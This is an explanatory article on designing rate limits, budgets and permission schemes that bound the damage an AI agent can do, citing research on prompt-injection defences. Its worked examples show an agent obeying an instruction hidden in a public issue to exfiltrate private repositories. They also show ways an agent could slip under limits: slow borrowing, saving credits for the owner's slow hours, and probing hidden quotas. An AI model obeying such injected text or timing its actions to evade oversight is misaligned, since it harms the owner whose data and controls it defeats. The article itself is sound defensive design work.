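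Two windows are not enough if both allow too many requests within the owner's reaction time. *RateLimit header fields for HTTP* (Polli, Martinez and Miller, 2026), a draft internet standard for telling clients about their limits, gives an example with quotas of 100 requests a minute and 1,000 a day. The minute quota alone would permit 144,000 requests a day, so the daily quota cuts the total sharply. But an agent at full speed can use the daily quota in about ten minutes, so an owner who takes ten minutes to react would have an exposure of 1,000 requests.

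GitHub's system can limit each user to between one and ten runs per window, but by default it exempts anyone with permission to change the project. An agent that starts runs through a maintainer's account would therefore escape the limit.

If unused credits expire, an agent can't save them indefinitely. When r credits arrive each minute and each lapses after A minutes, the agent can never hold more than rA credits. At two credits a minute, a lifetime of 15 minutes has the same effect as capping the balance at 30, which a token bucket can already do. A quota that lapses all at once gives users a reason to spend it before the deadline. Neither kind of expiry affects work that the agent has already prepared and stored in files.

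### A total for each task

A bucket keeps refilling, so an agent caught in a loop can run forever without exceeding its limit. Retry loops were the largest group in Khan's collection of budget overruns, with 27 of the 110 entries, although two people who sorted the entries agreed only moderately on which group each belonged to.

A lifetime cap ends the loop. Microsoft recommends one as a safety net alongside a token bucket, which controls the pace. With a cap of 100 emails for the task, the agent in the example would reach the limit after 35 minutes at the earliest, and the owner would lose at most 100 emails even after a full day's delay. But if the software starts a new task with a new cap, the count restarts and the owner could lose more than 100 in all.

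Choosing the total is harder than enforcing it. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) derives totals from records of similar tasks. The system counts an agent's tool calls, tokens, and calls that change data or contact someone outside. It sets each threshold so that 95% of past runs stayed below it. It also takes limits from the user's request, such as a single permitted recipient or a maximum of three emails.

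Du and colleagues tested the system against instructions that attackers had hidden in material the agent read. On the hardest of four benchmarks, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 38.7% to 16.5%, while the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before (80.4%, compared with 80.7%). They also added the controls one at a time on two sets of tasks:

| Controls in force | Attacks that succeed, telecom tasks | Attacks that succeed, open-ended tasks | Open-ended tasks completed without attack |
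|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3% | 53.7% | 68.3% |
| Limits from the request on single actions | 17.2% | 22.4% | 65.0% |
| Also totals from the request | 14.7% | 9.1% | 65.0% |
| Also a list of permitted tools | 6.4% | 5.9% | 70.0% |
| Also thresholds from past runs | 6.4% | 1.4% | 63.3% |

Most of the protection came from rules about single actions, such as who may receive an email. The totals helped considerably on the open-ended tasks and little on the telecom tasks. The drop in completed tasks in the last row may be due to chance, since the margin of error is about 12 percentage points.

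The thresholds from past runs are also not hard caps. When an agent reaches one, the system holds the call, prompts the agent to reconsider and raises the threshold by half. A threshold of 20 would rise to 30, then 45, then 67. This spares long but legitimate tasks, but an agent that keeps insisting will get through.

### Separate buckets by risk

If one bucket covers every action, the owner must choose between a limit that is too loose for payments and one that is too tight for reading files. Separate buckets avoid this. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a proposed set of rules for agents' access to tools, recommends lower limits for resource-intensive operations. It also requires limits for each combination of key and network address, so that someone who steals a key cannot quickly copy everything the key gives access to.

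GitHub lets its agents read but sends everything they write through a separate step with its own limits. By default, a run may assign work to only one other agent, which keeps chains of agents from multiplying.

The exposures of separate buckets add up, so the owner needs to divide the tolerable loss among them:

```
h1*(b1 + r1*T) + h2*(b2 + r2*T) + ... <= tolerable loss
```

Here h1 is the harm from one action of the first kind, h2 from one of the second, and so on. Suppose the owner can accept a loss of $1,000 in ten minutes. The 50 emails, at $10 each, account for $500 of that. If the agent also issues refunds of $50, the remaining $500 covers ten of them. The owner could allow ten refunds by setting a capacity of five and a refill of one every two minutes.

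This measure depends on correct labels. If a limiter labels a bulk deletion as an ordinary edit, it will count the deletion against the wrong bucket. Actions that look safe separately can also cause harm in combination. An agent could read 1,000 private files using a bucket with a high limit for reading, then send them all in a single email.

### Reserving allowance before acting

A limiter should deduct from the agent's allowance before an action starts, because it cannot undo the action if the agent turns out to have exceeded its allowance. *Agent libOS* reserves the most an action might use and deducts the full reservation if the actual use cannot be determined afterwards.

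*Bounded Agents* (2026) gives each resource a damage score between 0 and 1 and deducts that score from the agent's budget before each action. A helper can never reach more than its parent could, so an attacker who takes over the helper can do no more damage than the helper's remaining permissions and budget allow.

However, while allowance is reserved for one call, other calls can't use it. Khan's default method reserved four to six times the actual cost of a model call because the software has to assume a long response. With a $10 budget and calls that cost $1, reserving five times the cost allows two calls at once instead of ten. A more precise method reserved almost exactly the right amount but added about one to two seconds to each call. Some models also bill for hidden reasoning that the limit on response length does not cover, so even a cautious estimate can be too low for them.

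The accounting can be fast. In a test on one computer, *The Irreversibility Budget* measured 2.6 millionths of a second for a typical reservation and confirmation. That test kept everything in memory, though, and a real system would have to save each change and coordinate across machines.

### Approval for actions that cannot be undone

If an agent can delete a database in a single call, no refill rate makes that call safe. The tolerable number of such calls is zero, so no limit that allows any of them can satisfy the design rule. The owner can forbid the action or require a person to approve it each time. GitHub's system, for example, can hold chosen operations until a named reviewer approves them.

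Approval works only if the reviewer can tell a bad request from a good one. Parkinson and colleagues cite a report that users of one company's coding agent approved 93% of its permission requests. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, but a person who approves nearly everything may stop reading. Parkinson and colleagues recommend combining related requests into one and describing them from the system's own records, since an agent under an attacker's influence could write a misleading explanation.

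### Elastic least privilege

The remaining measure is to require more tokens when an agent repeats its requests. Parkinson and colleagues include this in a scheme they call elastic least privilege, in which a token bucket meters an agent's permissions for as long as the agent holds them.

They start from the principle of least privilege, which says that a program should have only the permissions its job requires. But an agent's job keeps changing. In their example, a coding assistant has a key that gives it access to about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every project its user can reach. To summarise the open issues in one project, it needs only two read-only tools. A narrower key would suit that task but not the next one, which might be to repair code.

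Under the scheme, the agent always holds a small set of baseline permissions, which do not use up its budget. It can borrow others from a range that its owner has set in advance. A loan ends when its time runs out, the agent returns the permission or the budget reaches zero. A ceiling forbids some combinations of permissions regardless of budget. In the example, an agent may not combine untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send information out or change things outside. The ceiling counts every permission the agent has held since its session began, so returning one does not reset it.

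The agent pays by the minute:

```
cost per minute = s * (h1*w1 + h2*w2 + ...)
```

Each borrowed permission has a power w, which is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The multiplier s rises as the session approaches the ceiling. It is 1.5 when the session includes one of the three forbidden ingredients and 3 when it includes two, and the system refuses the third. The factor h is fixed when the agent receives the permission. It starts at 1 and rises by 0.25 for each earlier request, including refused ones. Each addition halves every 30 minutes, so the charge for a new permission rises quickly during a burst of requests and falls again afterwards.

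The charges come out of a budget that refills like a token bucket. Since s and h are never below 1, the agent pays at least w for each minute it holds a permission. This gives a bound for any period of length t:

```
total of (power held * minutes held) <= budget at the start + r*t + top-ups
```

Top-ups are extra credits that the owner approves for a particular task. In the worked example, the capacity is 600 units and the refill is five a minute, so without top-ups the agent could hold at most 900 units' worth of permissions over an hour, such as 15 permissions to read for the whole hour. The higher prices usually let it hold far fewer.

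Parkinson and colleagues chose the example's figures to show how the scheme behaves and ran them through a short simulation. The figures are illustrative, not evidence that the scheme works. In one task, the agent repairs a failing build. It borrows permission to read the code for six minutes, adds permission to write for another six, and then returns both. This uses 93 units. Borrowing both for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240.

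In the next task, the agent summarises issues in a public project, and one issue contains an attacker's instruction to collect the code in the user's private repositories and publish it. The agent obeys and requests one repository each minute.

| Minute | Event |
|---|---|
| 92 | The agent borrows its first private repository, at 3.5 units a minute |
| 96 | It asks for permission to publish, and the ceiling refuses |
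| 99 | It borrows its eighth repository, and the total cost reaches 49.3 units a minute |
| 100 | It cannot afford a ninth, so the system asks the owner |
| 110 | The budget runs out and the agent loses all eight |
| 125 | It asks again for permission to publish, and the ceiling refuses |
| 130 | The request to the owner lapses unanswered |

The ninth request fails ten minutes before the money runs out because the agent must have enough to pay for ten minutes at the new price. If the price had not risen (h fixed at 1), the same rules would have let the agent borrow 13 repositories before a refusal.

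The agent held the eight repositories for between 11 and 18 minutes each, but it could have copied each one soon after gaining access and kept the copies after its access ended. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that "the bound limits exposure rather than harm", since a disclosure can happen in seconds. They would put irreversible actions under the ceiling or require approval for each use. In the example, the ceiling prevented the publication, and the budget limited how much private code the agent saw.

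An agent could see much more by borrowing one repository every five minutes and returning each after a minute. The charge settles at about nine units per loan, and the budget gains 25 units between loans, so it never runs low. The agent could read all 48 of the user's private repositories in four hours without any request reaching the owner. Charging for holding time suits permissions that become more dangerous the longer an agent has them, but the owner also needs to count repositories to limit how many an agent reads.

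The guarantees also require every action the agent takes to go through the system that issues permissions. A tool that stores its own password would let the agent act without those actions counting toward the limit. If withdrawing a permission takes time, the agent can exceed the bound by as much as the permissions it still holds allow during the delay.

### What tight limits cost

A limit that blocks harmful bursts also blocks useful ones. If the email agent has to tell 500 customers about a product recall, sending the emails will take at least 3 hours and 55 minutes with a capacity of 30 and a refill of two a minute. The owner could approve a temporary top-up that the agent can use only for this message and that expires afterwards. Raising the capacity permanently would let the agent send a burst of 500 emails every day.

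Some services also discard the excess. Amazon SES drops messages over the daily or per-second limit and does not try to deliver them later, according to AWS's *Errors related to the sending quotas for your Amazon SES account*. Unless the agent's software saves and resends those messages, some customers will never hear about the recall.

When a burst uses up a shared budget, ordinary work may have to wait. In the purchasing simulation in *The Irreversibility Budget*, a misbehaving workflow cut a normal workflow's throughput to 48%. Giving each workflow a separate budget, limited to 60% of the total, raised that throughput to 89% and kept the company within its overall limit. Before the burst, even a budget half the normal size let through 93% of ordinary purchases.

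An attacker can drain a shared budget on purpose, which stops the company's agents from working even if the attacker steals nothing. Agents can also tie up the budget by reserving allowance they never use. Expiry dates on reservations help, as do separate budgets and caps on any one agent's share. Parkinson and colleagues regard a drained budget as a loss of service, not a failure of safety, and would treat it as a sign that something needs investigation. That view is reasonable for an agent that edits code but less convincing for one that sends safety alerts, because a refused alert could itself cause harm.

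Refusals can create more traffic. An agent that retries immediately adds load to a service that has just refused it, and many agents waiting for the same reset may return at once. Polli and colleagues recommend adding small random differences to the waiting times. GitHub tells clients that exceed its secondary limits to wait for the time given in the response, or at least a minute if none is given. If requests keep failing, clients should wait exponentially longer after each attempt and give up after a set number of attempts. GitHub may ban an integration that keeps sending requests while it is limited. *OpenPort Protocol* requires the limiter to act before any tool starts, so that refused requests use as few of the service's resources as possible.

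Agents may also respond badly to being blocked. *Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) found that agents often turned to unsafe behaviour after ordinary errors, including rate-limit refusals. A refusal message should therefore state why the request was refused and when the agent can try again. When testing a new limit, the owner should also check how agents behave after a refusal.

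### Whether to show an agent its budget

Liu and colleagues' experiments with search budgets suggest that an agent plans its work better when it can see its remaining budget. Mortezaagha and Rahgozar's scheduler also needs the limits as input. But an agent that can see its balance and refill rate can also calculate when a large burst will be possible.

A displayed budget can cause a burst even if the agent isn't trying to exploit it. Polli and colleagues describe a service that allows 10,000 units per 1,000 seconds, an average of ten a second. If the whole quota is unused ten seconds before the period ends, the service reports that 10,000 units are available for the next ten seconds. A simple program that divides the units by the seconds would then send 1,000 units a second, a hundred times the intended average. Polli and colleagues recommend that the service report a smaller balance or a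 longer period, or add a second limit over a short window.

In the elastic scheme, an attacker who controls an agent may also learn from higher prices which resources hold sensitive data. Parkinson and colleagues suggest showing broad price bands instead of exact figures.

Hiding the budget is a weak defence. GitHub shows clients their main hourly limit but offers no way to check the secondary ones, and it keeps some of the rules secret. This makes a burst harder to plan, but an agent can still learn a lot by sending requests until one fails. Secrecy also makes honest agents more likely to exceed the limit by accident.

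It is better to set limits that hold even if the agent knows them. The bound b + rT applies whatever the agent knows, and Parkinson and colleagues designed their guarantees to hold whether or not the agent reads its prices. An owner who has set the capacity at 30 for a ten-minute reaction can show the agent its balance without raising the maximum of 50 emails. Showing the balance becomes dangerous if the agent also knows when the owner is slow to react, because it could save its credits for the night. The owner therefore has to apply the design rule to the hours when they react most slowly.

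An owner can also choose which budget to show the agent. Seeing what is left of a fixed total, such as 40 of its 100 searches, helps the agent plan without rewarding it for waiting. The balance of the bucket that controls its pace matters mainly for timing, which the software around the agent could handle without telling the model.

Parkinson and colleagues propose an experiment to test whether visible prices change what agents do. It would compare agents that see no prices, agents told to prefer fewer permissions, agents that see prices without a binding budget, and agents that see prices and have a binding budget. This would separate the effect of information from that of enforcement. The proposed experiment would measure which permissions agents choose, how long they hold them and whether they finish their tasks. To find out whether agents also time their spending, the researchers would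 have to record when each agent spends its budget and give some agents a reason to wait.
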